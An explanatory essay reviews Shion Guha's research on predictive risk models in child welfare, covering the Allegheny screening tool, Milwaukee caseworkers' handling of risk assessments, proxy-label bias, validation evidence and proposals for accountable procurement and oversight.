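# Shion Guha on predictive risk models and accountable government algorithms

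## Predictive risk models and Guha's fieldwork in child welfare, 2020 to 2022

Shion Guha is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto who studies how governments use algorithms, mainly in child welfare services, which respond to child abuse and neglect. He holds a doctorate from Cornell, according to his University of Toronto profile, and he helped found human-centered data science, which combines statistical modelling with interpretive study of the people and institutions behind the data. Much of his work concerns predictive risk models, statistical models that use past records to estimate how likely a person or family is to have a bad outcome. Guha thinks agencies have often built and used these models badly, but he told the University of Toronto for an article about his research that he is "not against algorithm implementation."

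### How a predictive risk model reaches a decision

The best-known predictive risk model in child welfare is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. State law lets the county either investigate or dismiss a large class of these reports, and since 2016 screeners have seen a score from the tool when making that choice.

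To build a model of this kind, analysts begin with old reports whose aftermath they already know. For each child they have a row of facts from county records and a yes or no: did a certain event follow within two years? The version in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) used more than 100 facts per child and a standard method called logistic regression, which has this form:

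p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the estimated probability of the event, each x is a fact about the child or family, and each b is a weight. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the estimates best match what happened in past cases. In an invented example, if z is −2 for a child, the estimate is about 12 percent. If the child also had an earlier report, and that fact had a weight of 1, z would rise to −1 and the estimate to about 27 percent. When a new call comes in, the software does the same calculation with the family's records and produces a score from 1 to 20. If the call concerns several children, the screener sees the highest score.

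The 2018 version estimated the chance that a child would be placed away from home if the county investigated, and the chance of a new report if it did not. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) later described the target as a safety problem so serious that a judge orders the child's removal within two years. These are all proxy labels, recorded events that stand in for the harm itself, and Guha later tested how well they do so. The score goes to a worker and does not itself open an investigation. The worker has discretion, the freedom to judge a case and depart from a rule or a score.

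Allegheny County wanted more accurate and consistent decisions, according to its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Saxena (2022), in *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, describes other agencies with heavy workloads and high staff turnover, to which algorithms promise efficiency and lower costs. The press attacks these agencies both when they take children from their parents and when a child they left at home comes to harm, so a method that looks objective appeals to them. There is also a respectable scientific argument for these tools, since decades of research in psychology and medicine have found that statistical formulas outperform experts at prediction. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, cite a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey in which 26 states had considered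 predictive analytics for child welfare and 11 were using it.

### What the 2020 review found in the models

Guha's research on these systems began with a literature review led by Devansh Saxena, then his doctoral student at Marquette University in Milwaukee, and co-written with Karla Badillo-Urquiola and Pamela Wisniewski of the University of Central Florida. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) covered 50 documents on algorithms in US child welfare: 43 peer-reviewed papers and seven agency reports. Of these, 27 discussed actual systems and 23 proposed new ones.

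The methods were mostly old and simple. Generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, appeared in 28 of the 50, and supervised machine learning, such as decision trees, in 13. One team got higher accuracy with more complex methods but went back to a regression so that it could explain the results.

Of the 50 models, 28 estimated the risk of future maltreatment and 15 recommended a type of placement for a child. Five were designed to identify the characteristics of a successful placement, and only two to match children with suitable foster parents. The reviewers call the dominant approach deficit-based because it uses negative facts about a family to predict a bad event. Thirty papers used a child's traumatic experiences as predictors and 26 used the parents' needs and risky behaviour, while 11 used any of the child's strengths.

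Two of the reviewed papers used a characteristic of the agency, such as unfilled posts, and one used a characteristic of the caseworker, such as caseload, but none of the maltreatment-risk models used either. What happens to a child depends partly on the service. The reviewers cite a San Diego County study in which 70 percent of moves between placements had systemic or policy causes. A model without such variables can attribute differences in outcome only to families. This is a good reason to be suspicious of these models, though counting variables does not show how much adding the missing ones would improve a maltreatment forecast.

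Saxena and colleagues also worry that regressions that fit ordinary cases tend to do poorly on the most severe abuse, which is rare but is what an agency most wants to catch. They acknowledge that earlier studies had found risk models more accurate than unaided judgement at predicting events such as maltreatment. However, the models were not useful to the people who had to work with them. The team could learn little about this problem from published papers, so they planned to go into an agency.

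### Eight months at a Milwaukee agency

From August 2019 to March 2020, Saxena observed a private non-profit agency in Milwaukee that served about 900 families and 1,300 children under contract to the state of Wisconsin. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) draws on 55 meetings and 20 interviews. Fifteen of the meetings were for planning new cases, and the other 40 were about permanency, which means returning children to their parents or placing them with adoptive parents or legal guardians.

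The agency received families only after state investigators had confirmed abuse or neglect. Wisconsin's hotline had a risk algorithm, but it was used at an earlier stage, to which Saxena had no access. He observed something closer to risk assessment, in which a worker fills in a scored questionnaire about a person or family. The answers may later become data for a predictive risk model. Saxena and his coauthors call all of the agency's tools algorithms, since each takes in data and produces an output. The difference matters when using the study as evidence about models like Allegheny's.

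Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) is a 104-item questionnaire designed to help the people around a child talk about what the child needs. Wisconsin also uses the scores in a formula that recommends mental health services, a level of foster home from 1 to 5, and the amount the state pays the foster parents. A caseworker scores each child within 30 days of arrival in care and every six months after that. Because the state pays more for children with greater needs, a foster parent who helps a child settle earns less after the next scoring.

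Staff disliked almost everything about this arrangement. A proper assessment requires talking to teachers and relatives, but overloaded caseworkers spoke only to the foster parents, who had a reason to exaggerate. The form covers the past 30 days of behaviour, so it misses trauma that surfaces once a year. Of the 20 interviewees, 18 acknowledged that caseworkers changed the scores until the formula gave the payment they thought was right. Even so, 12 said the first assessment gave them a useful baseline.

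The sex-trafficking screen is a threshold rule for foster children over ten. Workers tick indicators such as unexplained money or clothes, or travel out of the area. If they tick three "at-risk" indicators, or one "high-risk" or "confirmed" indicator, they must refer the child to a specialist anti-trafficking team, which then assigns its own case manager. Many interviewees valued the list because it taught them signs they had never looked for, but they objected to the compulsory referral. A supervisor on the specialist team called the screen "overused" and said the team was getting a large number of calls about children who did not need it.

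The agency itself created 7ei, or Seven Essential Ingredients. A team meets to score a child and the caregivers on seven subjects, including the child's exposure to trauma, ability to regulate emotion, relationships and sense of identity. The team uses the scores to plan next steps and to see whether a case is improving, but no formula converts them into a decision. Managers had resisted a single overall index because they expected staff to manipulate it.

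| Tool | What follows from the result | Effect on professional expertise | Effect of its type of decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANS | Services, level of foster home, foster parents' pay | 80% negative | 90% negative |
| Trafficking screen | Compulsory referral above a threshold | 70% positive | 75% negative |
| 7ei | Discussion and a plan by the team | 85% positive | 85% positive |
| Legal Permanency Status | A rating of the current placement | 40% positive | 60% negative |

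The percentages are shares of the 20 interviewees, whose answers Saxena and colleagues coded. The researchers explain the contrast chiefly by the kind of help each tool gives. Staff resented tools that handed down a result and liked 7ei, which left the judgement to them. That explanation looks incomplete because of the fourth tool, Legal Permanency Status. Like 7ei, it tracks a case without predicting anything, and teams filled it in together, yet most staff were indifferent to it and left it to the end of 35 of the 40 permanency meetings. Its categories were vague, the state required it, and judges and district attorneys controlled the outcome it rated. The agency had also supported 7ei in ways that have little to do with its design as an algorithm, by training staff in the theory behind it, giving them specialist supervision and setting aside time in meetings for it.

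The agency had also developed 7ei itself, and the people praising it were agency employees. They often mentioned an independent study that had found better placement outcomes for teams using trauma-informed care with 7ei, though only the program director could say where to find it. That study covered the whole package, so it can't show whether the scoring sheet or the training led to the better outcomes. However, 11 of the 20 said that 7ei added tasks to an already heavy workload.

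### The framework, and one boy's case

The 2021 paper organizes these observations into a framework called Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector (ADMAPS), which has three elements, each with three dimensions. Human discretion covers professional expertise, value judgements and experienced workers' rules of thumb. Bureaucratic process covers resources, administration and training, and law. Algorithmic decision-making covers the data, the type of support the tool gives, and the uncertainty of its result. The paper's central claim is that improving one element often damages another, so nobody can judge a tool by its formula alone.

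One supervisor described a 12-year-old boy with a history of sexual trauma whom the agency had known for many years. He met several criteria on the trafficking screen, so the team had to refer him. The screen recorded which indicators were ticked but not what caused them, and its rule turned uncertain signs into a definite instruction. The supervisor believed she knew what lay behind the boy's behaviour and found the referral "very odd", but state policy made the screen compulsory, so she had no discretion to change the result. The case went to a team that was already short of resources.

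The framework locates the conflict well but doesn't establish who was right. The supervisor's account ends with the referral, and a compulsory screen is partly meant to catch cases where people who know a child well have stopped seeing the danger. Finding out whether the rule does more good than harm would require following the referred children and counting how many the specialists judged to be at real risk.

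### Repair work

Saxena and Guha then described how these tools affected caseworkers' practice. Their paper covers two years and 80 meetings. Its 20 interviews appear to be the same ones used in the 2021 account, since the participants' numbers, jobs and some of their words match. So the paper adds detail to that account but does not independently confirm it.

The new material is mostly about the altered CANS scores. One consultant described a child who became depressed every year around the holidays, when a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. Staff raised the child's scores beforehand. When no home at the recommended level had a place, workers changed the scores until the recommendation matched a home that did. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to do this without attracting attention. Saxena and Guha call this repair work, the extra labour of making a faulty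 system serve the families it is meant for. A program director rejected the word "gaming". She said a caseworker's job is to bend contradictory policies into something usable, and she saw CANS as another policy.

The repairs also caused problems. Policymakers had expected payments to fall as good care reduced children's needs, but the agency's data specialists described several cases in which the payment kept rising. Exaggerated scores also led to children receiving therapy they did not need. The altered scores stay in the records, where a future modeller could mistake them for facts about children's mental health.

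### Do algorithms save time or money?

In July 2022, on the Radical AI podcast episode *Should the Government use AI?*, Guha said that governments adopt algorithms to raise efficiency and cut costs, but that empirical work shows they do neither and often add a new layer to the bureaucracy. He was referring to more than the Milwaukee study, but that study is the evidence he knows best, and it supports part of his claim.

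The fieldwork shows the new layer of work, which includes assessments every six months, a specialist team overloaded with referrals, and scores that staff must produce and then repair. The evidence on costs is thinner. Some foster payments rose and some therapy was wasted, but neither paper totals what the agency or the state spent before or after CANS. Not every inflated payment was a loss, either. Staff said that the basic rate was too low and that foster parents had given children up because they could not afford to keep them, and failed placements are also expensive. Saxena did not measure efficiency, either by timing the work or by comparing the agency with one that lacked the tools, and eight interviewees thought CANS helped allocate resources.

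The sample also limits the findings. Both papers study a single agency, and Saxena and Guha warn that practice and policy differ between states. Neither includes interviews with parents or children. The researchers sought out experienced staff, so the 20 interviewees include eight supervisors and only two case managers, the people who do most of the scoring. They did not observe a hotline model, so the study cannot show whether a model like Allegheny's saves call screeners time. That would take a different kind of research, such as Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), which treats workload as an outcome to measure.

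Guha was less sweeping elsewhere in the same Radical AI interview. He said that human judgement in government is biased too, and that Allegheny County had largely done the best it could and had improved outcomes in several ways. He told the University of Toronto only that the gains in efficiency and cost are "debatable", which is about the strongest claim the Milwaukee evidence supports.

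## What risk scores measure: Guha's tests and argument, 2022 to 2026

A model trained on the Milwaukee agency's altered CANS scores would reflect the caseworkers' workarounds as well as the children's needs. Guha discussed this general problem in two seminars in 2023, one in Toronto on 27 September, according to the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* (2023), and the other in Seattle. The abstract in the University of Washington's *RAISE Seminar* states that predictive risk models (PRMs) often get their training data from older risk assessments, and includes the question, "But what exactly are these PRMs predicting?"

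Guha gave his answer in a public lecture at the library in London, Ontario, on 25 September 2025. According to the abstract in the Starling Centre's *AI Won't Fix Our Social Problems*, many models reproduce how institutions respond to people and do not predict the outcomes they are supposed to predict. He made the same argument in *Researching AI Applications in Child Welfare*, a set of slides by him and Joanna Redden of Western University for CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection. The main takeaway of his part, "When Prediction Becomes Policy", is that "risk models often learn the intervention system, not latent harm."

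Guha's argument starts with an agency's records, which mostly list the agency's own actions, such as investigations and placements, because nobody sees much of the harm. Analysts therefore use one of these actions as a proxy label for harm, and the model estimates the chance of that action. That chance depends partly on the danger to the child and partly on who gets reported, how busy the office is and what workers think of the family. When the agency uses the scores to decide where to look, its new actions become the labels for the next version of the model.

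### A worked example

In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 families, and 50 families in each group have a case of serious harm, a rate of 5 percent. The agency investigates 400 families in Group A and 200 in Group B, regardless of harm. Perhaps Group A uses public clinics whose staff report more often. An analyst trains a model to predict investigations, and the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its scores match the real investigation rates. Every family in Group A gets a score of 0.40, and every family in Group B gets 0.20.

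A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a random family with the event has a higher score than a random family without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. This model's AUC is 0.62 for investigations and 0.50 for harm. Suppose the agency trusts the scores and moves 50 investigations from Group B to Group A. The retrained model scores Group A at 0.45 and Group B at 0.15. Its AUC for investigations rises to 0.68, but its scores still contain no information about harm. This is the "self-fulfilling feedback that inflates accuracy" described in Guha's abstract.

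The example assumes the worst case, in which investigators ignore harm. Real investigators do not, and to the extent that they find real danger, a model trained on their actions will detect it too. The argument therefore shows how a model can fail, but measuring how badly a particular model fails requires data.

Something close to this example has happened in American health care. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a working paper with 35 authors including Guha, describes an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost. The algorithm looked well calibrated across racial groups when analysts checked it against costs. But Black patients cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had more trouble getting care. When researchers checked the scores against more direct measures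 of health, they found large racial disparities.

That is measurement bias, a systematic gap between a record and what it is supposed to measure. Guha's abstract also names outcome leakage and survivorship bias. Outcome leakage means that the inputs already contain information about the outcome, as when a worker who has decided that a family is dangerous fills in the questionnaire to match. Survivorship bias comes from using only the cases that got past an earlier filter. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) started with 82,211 records of children named in reports, but trained the second version of the tool on cases drawn from the 45,801 that screeners had sent for investigation. Nobody knows what investigating the others would have led to.

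### Tests on forms and casenotes

Guha's group had begun testing this kind of data before the seminars. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022), Saxena, Repaci and colleagues examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM). More than 30 states have adopted WARM, and developers have turned it into more complex algorithms. For an earlier project, researchers had read the casenotes for 2,000 cases in Washington State and coded the risks in them as numbers, so Saxena and his coauthors could compare what caseworkers wrote about a family with how they scored it.

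The form recorded "no risk" in 31.5 percent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, 27.2 percent where they described economic hardship, and 25 percent where they described medical evidence of sexual abuse. Conversely, it recorded a moderate or higher risk in 45.4 percent of cases where the notes indicated no risk from a child's inability to protect themselves.

The same caseworker wrote both accounts, and they can differ for good reasons, so these figures are not error rates. A worker might give sexual abuse a high score because it happened, but write in the notes that the child is now safe because a parent stepped in. Still, an analyst who trains a model only on the forms sees just one of the accounts and cannot tell when the two conflict.

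The team also used a regression to test which items on the form were associated with the overall risk rating. A parent's "cooperation with agency" had the largest coefficient. Each step towards a worse rating multiplied the odds of a high-risk classification by 1.52. Parents rated poorly on cooperation also tended to be rated poorly on parenting skills and nurturance. Saxena and colleagues suspect that a caseworker who struggles to engage a parent rates that parent worse on everything. That would be outcome leakage, but a parent who refuses contact may also be a danger to the child. The regression can't separate these explanations because caseworkers supplied both the items and the overall rating.

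Casenotes might contain the information that the forms leave out. In *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022) did the first computational analysis of child welfare casenotes, at the same agency as the ethnography. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They found kinds of work that the ethnography had missed, and that the balance of power between caseworkers, birth parents and foster parents varied by type of family.

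A year later, Saxena, Moon and colleagues analysed 12,391 notes on 462 families in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023). This time they gave the program starting words such as "drug", "support", "rent" and "court" to make it look for four kinds of factor: risks in the family, protective factors, economic conditions and procedures. Of the 19 topics, four were about risks in the family and eight were about procedures. The starting words helped shape the topics, so those counts do not measure importance. The individual notes are more persuasive. In one, a woman's partner kicked down her apartment door, and a caseworker asked the housing company to move her. It had nothing available, and she would have to wait until September to see if something came up. A predictive risk model would be unlikely to include the housing shortage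 that kept her there, though it might well include domestic violence.

The team concluded that the system itself adds risk, because caseworkers watch parents too closely and parents have little say in decisions. They also divided the notes on families with more than 40 contacts into ten successive parts and found that the prominent topics changed over the life of a case. From this they argue that a score from a single day cannot give a complete picture of a family. That is true, but an incomplete forecast can still be useful, and they did not test whether such changes make forecasts worse.

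### Can the records predict how a case ends?

In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) studied records for 277 families that had left a program that aims to return children to their birth parents. More than 80 percent of cases had ended in reunification, and the researchers tested whether a predictive model could identify the ones that had not.

The team used two common risk assessments and a set of 19 topics from the casenotes. Parents rate their own attitudes on the Adult Adolescent Parenting Inventory (AAPI), and caseworkers use the North Carolina Family Assessment Scale (NCFAS) to rate how the family functions. The team trained 14 classifiers on different combinations of these three sources, using 70 percent of the families for training and the rest for testing. Because few cases ended without reunification, they added synthetic ones until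 the two outcomes were equally common in the training data.

The table gives results for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. The counts in brackets follow from the published percentages and sample sizes.

| Input | Overall accuracy | Share of non-reunified cases identified |
|---|---|---|
| AAPI | 86.4% | 16.7% (1 of 6) |
| NCFAS | 80.6% | 9.1% (1 of 11) |
| AAPI and NCFAS | 82.5% | 0% (0 of 7) |
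| Casenote topics | 70.2% | 35.7% (5 of 14) |

The high accuracy figures mean little, because a program that predicted reunification for every family in the AAPI test would also have been right 86.4 percent of the time. The casenote topics did somewhat better at identifying families that did not reunite, but they also wrongly flagged 22.9 percent of those that did. Moon and colleagues conclude that the assessments are largely irrelevant to how cases end, that the notes are not suitable for prediction either, and that researchers should move away from predictive algorithms in child welfare.

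That last conclusion is too broad for this evidence. The study covers one agency, and one more correct prediction would have doubled the AAPI result. Hotline scores rank families, but the team used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and did not report whether the models ranked families in a useful order. Most importantly, discharge does not measure maltreatment, because a child can go home and come to harm, or stay in foster care when home would have been safe.

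This also makes the study awkward evidence for Guha's main argument. Caseworkers and courts decide on discharge, so if models mostly learn how institutions behave, they should be able to predict it, but these models could not. The study shows that two widely used questionnaires did little to predict discharge at this agency, which is a good reason to test them before building models on them, but it doesn't show that models learn the agency's response.

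### When past interventions changed the outcome

Guha's CELCIS slides have the subtitle "Why we cannot predict 'risk' without modelling the intervention." Liu and colleagues give the formal version of this argument. Let X be the facts about a family, let D be 1 if the agency stepped in and 0 if it did not, and let Y be the outcome, here harm to a child. Each family has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the intervention and Y(0) without it, but the records show only one. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for past families with those facts, whether or not the agency stepped in.

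Suppose 30 percent of one type of family would come to harm without help and 10 percent with it, and the agency helped 80 percent of these families, chosen at random. The records will show harm in 14 percent of them (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30). Suppose 20 percent of a second type would come to harm without help, and the agency helped none of them. A model trained on these records ranks the second type as riskier, although the first is in more danger without help. If screeners then dismiss reports about the first type because of the low scores, harm among those families will rise to 30 percent.

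So a low score can mean that a family is safe, or that similar families used to get effective help. The score also becomes unreliable when that help changes, or when an agency adopts a model from a place with different services.

Two clearer quantities to estimate are E[Y(0) | X], the risk if nobody intervenes, and E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the difference that intervening would make. The people at highest risk may not be the people whom intervening would help most. Liu and colleagues describe an American program that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to claim benefits and sent the high scorers to compulsory job services. The predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

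Liu and colleagues accept that agencies may have moral reasons to put the people in the greatest danger first, even when others would benefit more. They also acknowledge that effects are much harder to estimate than risks. Without an experiment, analysts have to assume that nothing missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. This is hard to believe in child welfare, where caseworkers act on what they see in the home. Guha goes further in his slides than in the joint paper, writing that prediction that ignores intervention "becomes punishment." That depends on how the agency uses the score, since it could also respond to a high score by offering the family help.

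### The check against hospital injuries

Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the Allegheny tool, acknowledge "valid concerns" that such models predict the system's response and not the underlying risk. In the second version, they dropped the part that predicted new reports. Their reasons included that reports are the most racially disproportionate stage of the process and that these scores added nothing to the placement scores when checked against injuries.

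They answer this worry by testing the scores on something the agency does not decide. If a model has learned only whom caseworkers investigate and whom judges remove from their homes, its scores should not predict which children end up in hospital. For the main comparison, they linked county records to those of the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh for 47,305 children with maltreatment reports between April 2010 and May 2016. They compared the 5 percent of children with the highest scores for placement risk with the 50 percent with the lowest.

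| Emergency or inpatient visit | Highest-scoring 5%, per 100 children | Lowest-scoring 50%, per 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The scores were not linked to cancer, which served as a placebo test. Maltreatment does not cause childhood cancer, so a link would have suggested that the scores were measuring something other than maltreatment, such as how often families use the hospital.

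This is good evidence that the Allegheny scores contain information about danger to children. Both groups in the worked example above had the same rate of harm, but here the rates differ by a factor of three for all injuries and about ten for abuse injuries. The finding rules out the extreme version of the proxy-label argument for this tool, although Guha claims only that models "often" learn the intervention system.

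Moon and colleagues object that the agency would probably have intervened in high-risk families, which confounds the comparison. The scores could not have prompted those interventions, because the county started using the tool in August 2016, after the last of these reports. But families with high scores probably got more attention anyway. If that attention protected children, it would have reduced their injuries and made the scores look less predictive than they were. If it led caseworkers to take children to hospital more often, or doctors to suspect abuse more readily, it would have made the scores look more predictive than they were. Extra attention seems unlikely to account for the whole threefold difference in injuries of every kind.

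The results by race are a bigger problem for the defenders. For the second version of the tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared children in the high-risk category with all the others. The odds ratio for a later injury was 1.89 for non-Black children and 1.41 for Black children. For abuse injuries, the ratios were 1.60 and 1.23. Measurement bias would produce this gap if the agency acted on less serious danger in Black families, but differences in hospital use could also produce it. The placebo test also failed for non-Black children, with an odds ratio for cancer of 1.68 (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43).

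Hospital records are also a narrow measure of harm. Most maltreatment cases involve neglect, which often leaves no injury to treat. Even in the highest-scoring group, 98 of every 100 children had no recorded visit for an abuse injury, so a very high score does not mean that such abuse is likely.

Some advocates of these models now recommend this kind of check. The *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, a guide for states posted on the North Carolina legislature's website, advises states to validate a model against serious injuries or deaths that it was not trained to predict. More states may soon have to decide whether to run such a check, since the US Administration for Children and Families is promoting the models in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026).

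### What greater accuracy does when help is scarce

Guha's newest argument applies even to models with good labels. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, consider an agency that can act only on the few people with the highest scores. They assume two groups whose true risk, Z, follows bell curves of the same width, with averages that differ by Δ. Each person's score is

Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε

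where ε is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how faithfully the score follows the true risk. The agency selects everyone whose score is above a threshold t, which rises as resources get scarcer. If D is the higher-risk group's chance of selection divided by the other group's, then for high thresholds ln D grows roughly as t × ρ × Δ. Scarcity and accuracy multiply each other's effect.

Their simulation used group averages of 0.8 and 0.3. If the score is perfectly accurate, the formula for Y makes the first group about 1.5 times as likely to be selected when the agency can select half of everyone, and almost 4 times as likely when it can select one person in a hundred. With a very noisy score (ρ = 0.2), the ratio at one in a hundred is only about 1.3, because random error in the score leads to more people from the lower-scoring group being selected.

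The team found the same pattern when they added noise to real scores. One set covered 583 families at the Children's Aid Society of Toronto. Each family's score was the share of its casenotes that showed no progress towards the agency's goals, making it another proxy for danger based on a record of agency work. The other set covered about 135,000 American breast cancer patients. The average predicted risk of dying within five years was 0.418 for Black patients and 0.325 for white patients, so as the ranking became more accurate, it selected Black patients at an increasingly higher rate.

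The cancer result is not obviously a trap. If the scarce resource is faster treatment, the aim is presumably to give more of it to the patients in the greatest danger, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not measure whether a disparity helps or harms anyone. The effect of a more accurate score depends on where the gap between the groups comes from. If the gap reflects real danger, the score gets help to more of the people who need it, but if an agency created the gap by investigating 400 families in one group and 200 in the other regardless of harm, the score makes that mistake worse.

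## Guha's proposals for accountable government algorithms, 2022 to 2026

Guha thinks an agency should find out whether it wants a risk score before anyone builds one. In *Why we shouldn't "move fast and break things"*, an early 2022 Schwartz Reisman Institute interview, he described doing this with child welfare services in Wisconsin. For about a year, he held workshops with researchers, department heads and caseworkers. The government wanted to balance spending against results for children, while people working in the system wanted every child to do well. Guha found it very hard to reconcile these values, because people talk about their objectives but seldom about what they value.

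The Wisconsin services wanted help learning from case histories, not an algorithm that estimated risk. When a new child arrived, they hoped to find earlier children with similar stories and see which services had led to good outcomes. Guha said that if they had simply given him data, he would have built a risk-based system that produced poor outcomes.

Nobody built that system, so any judgment of it is a guess. Its search for similar cases would also depend on the agency's records. Someone would have to decide which cases are similar and what counts as a good outcome, and the services that helped an earlier child may no longer exist. But a caseworker could read an old case and see why it doesn't fit, which is much harder to do with a score of 17 out of 20. Guha's list of participants includes no parents or children, so the workshops showed what the services wanted, which may differ from what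 families wanted.

### Designing and buying a tool

If an agency wants a tool, human-centered data science provides a procedure for designing it. The designers start from existing theory, which in child welfare means social work. They then use participatory design, working with the people who will use the system and those it will affect. Guha adds speculative design, which means imagining a world with something else in place of the model. For example, a hotline might have more screeners instead of a score.

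Guha said that participatory design lets the people affected by a system decide how to design and interpret it, but his example was of child welfare specialists interpreting his models. Specialists and families can disagree, for instance about whether frequent home visits are support or surveillance, and he did not say whose view would take priority.

Most agencies buy their tools. Guha told Radical AI that government contracts go to the lowest bidder, which at the local level is often a small private company or a startup. He thinks officials who know little about algorithms are easy to impress. He proposes hiring more technical staff within government and, as he told the University of Toronto, including non-technical experts in purchasing decisions. For example, a caseworker might notice that a questionnaire has no place to record that a family lives far from any shop selling fresh food.

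Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), including Guha, add in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* that restrictive contracts can prevent workers from finding out how a model works. They want agencies to be able to run language models on their own computers, and they want developers to be responsible for justifying a tool's effects. A developer selling a tool will usually find a way to justify it, so this requirement only helps if someone else can reject the justification. Guha does not say whether the non-technical experts could veto a purchase.

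### Tests, audits and checkpoints

The next step is to test label validity, or how well the recorded event represents the outcome of interest. The abstract of Guha's 2025 lecture, published by the Starling Centre, promises practical tests for this and recommends replacing the "risk of agency action" as a target with concrete objectives for safety and support. The comparison of Allegheny's scores with hospital injuries is one possible test, but the abstract does not set a passing threshold. An agency would still have to decide whether that result was good enough, given that the link between scores and injuries was weaker for Black children.

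Guha also proposes participatory audits, in which practitioners and affected communities help decide what to test and what counts as failure. This could change an audit's result, since a parents' group might count every needless investigation as a failure, while an overall accuracy figure would hide most of them. GRACE (2025), an organisation Guha co-directs, also lists these audits in its account of the lecture, alongside "governance checkpoints" for deployment. Neither account says who would run a checkpoint or what result would stop a tool from being deployed.

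His lab's own documents may contain more detail. According to his University of Toronto faculty profile, *Shion Guha*, the lab produces assessment protocols, procurement checklists and implementation guides that institutions can use immediately. The profile does not describe their contents. It also mentions a newsletter for practitioners called *The Public Interest Technologist*.

The power to stop a tool matters because an agency can consult people and then ignore them. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied 22 documents about the Allegheny tool and police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. They argue that agencies record participation in forms that are easy to process, such as attendance figures and coded comments, and filter out demands not to deploy a system at all. They call this the legibility trap. Detroit had a fully documented participation process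 that changed nothing. Oakland partly escaped the trap through an ordinance on buying surveillance technology, though the ordinance's own organisers saw its exception for urgent circumstances as a loophole.

Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases to illustrate different forms of the trap, so their study cannot show how common it is. But they identify a weakness in Guha's proposal. If a participatory audit can only produce a report, an agency can publish the report and launch the tool anyway.

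Guha wants tools evaluated in the field for six months to a year before full use, rather than the common six weeks. The extra time would show whether workers understand the tool and whether they start changing its inputs, as they did with CANS in Milwaukee. Even a year would be too short to check a forecast like Allegheny's, which covers two years, so an agency would need to test the forecast on old cases or keep following the new ones after the trial.

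### Who answers for a tool

Guha holds the officials who fund and mandate a tool more responsible for it than the caseworkers who use it. He told Radical AI that if a state legislature requires every child welfare worker to use an algorithm, the individual caseworker has no choice. People blame caseworkers and police officers because those are the officials they meet. He would look instead at who provided the money, possibly a senior official or political appointee with a pet project. Part of his solution is political, since voters can replace the leaders who make these decisions.

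This argument is strongest for compulsory tools like Wisconsin's trafficking screen and weaker in Allegheny, where screeners can disagree with the score. Senior officials are responsible for giving screeners a bad tool, but screeners who are free to reject a score share responsibility for following it.

How much responsibility a worker has depends on the rules for overriding the tool. Guha told the University of Toronto that frontline workers need leeway to decide case by case. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute interview, he asked whether everyone should be able to override a tool or only supervisors, and how an agency should record disagreements. He pointed out that an experienced worker may think the algorithm is wrong but follow it anyway because they fear a supervisor will punish them.

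A record of overrides would help an agency find faults, for example if many workers rejected high scores for the same reason, but it could also discourage workers from overriding scores. Guha described a similar problem with police body cameras on Radical AI, in which an officer who lets speeding drivers off with a warning may stop doing so if someone could later audit the footage. A caseworker who overrode a high score would have even more to fear if the child later came to harm. Guha has raised the right questions, but he did not say who should be able to read the record or how to protect workers who disagree in good faith.

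### Comparison with Canada's federal rules

Canada's federal government already has rules on many of these points. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an impact assessment and publish the results before it launches a system. The assessment gives the system a level from I to IV, with stricter requirements at higher levels. These rules may have changed since, because the Secretariat planned a revised version for late spring 2025, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, its page about the directive's fourth review.

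| Question | Guha's proposals | Directive, 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the system? | Officials who fund and mandate it | The program's assistant deputy minister, or another named person |
| Who reviews it? | Practitioners and affected communities | Qualified experts: at least one from level II, two at level IV |
| Who can refuse to launch it? | Guha does not say | The deputy head at level III, the Treasury Board at level IV |
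| Who makes the final decision about a person? | A worker with room to disagree | A human at levels III and IV |
| How long is the field trial? | Six months to a year | No minimum |

The directive is much clearer than Guha about who has the authority to stop a system. It also deals with restrictive contracts by requiring the government to keep the right to test a company's software and to let outsiders audit it. But the expert review does not have to include the people a system affects, and a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of holding the review.

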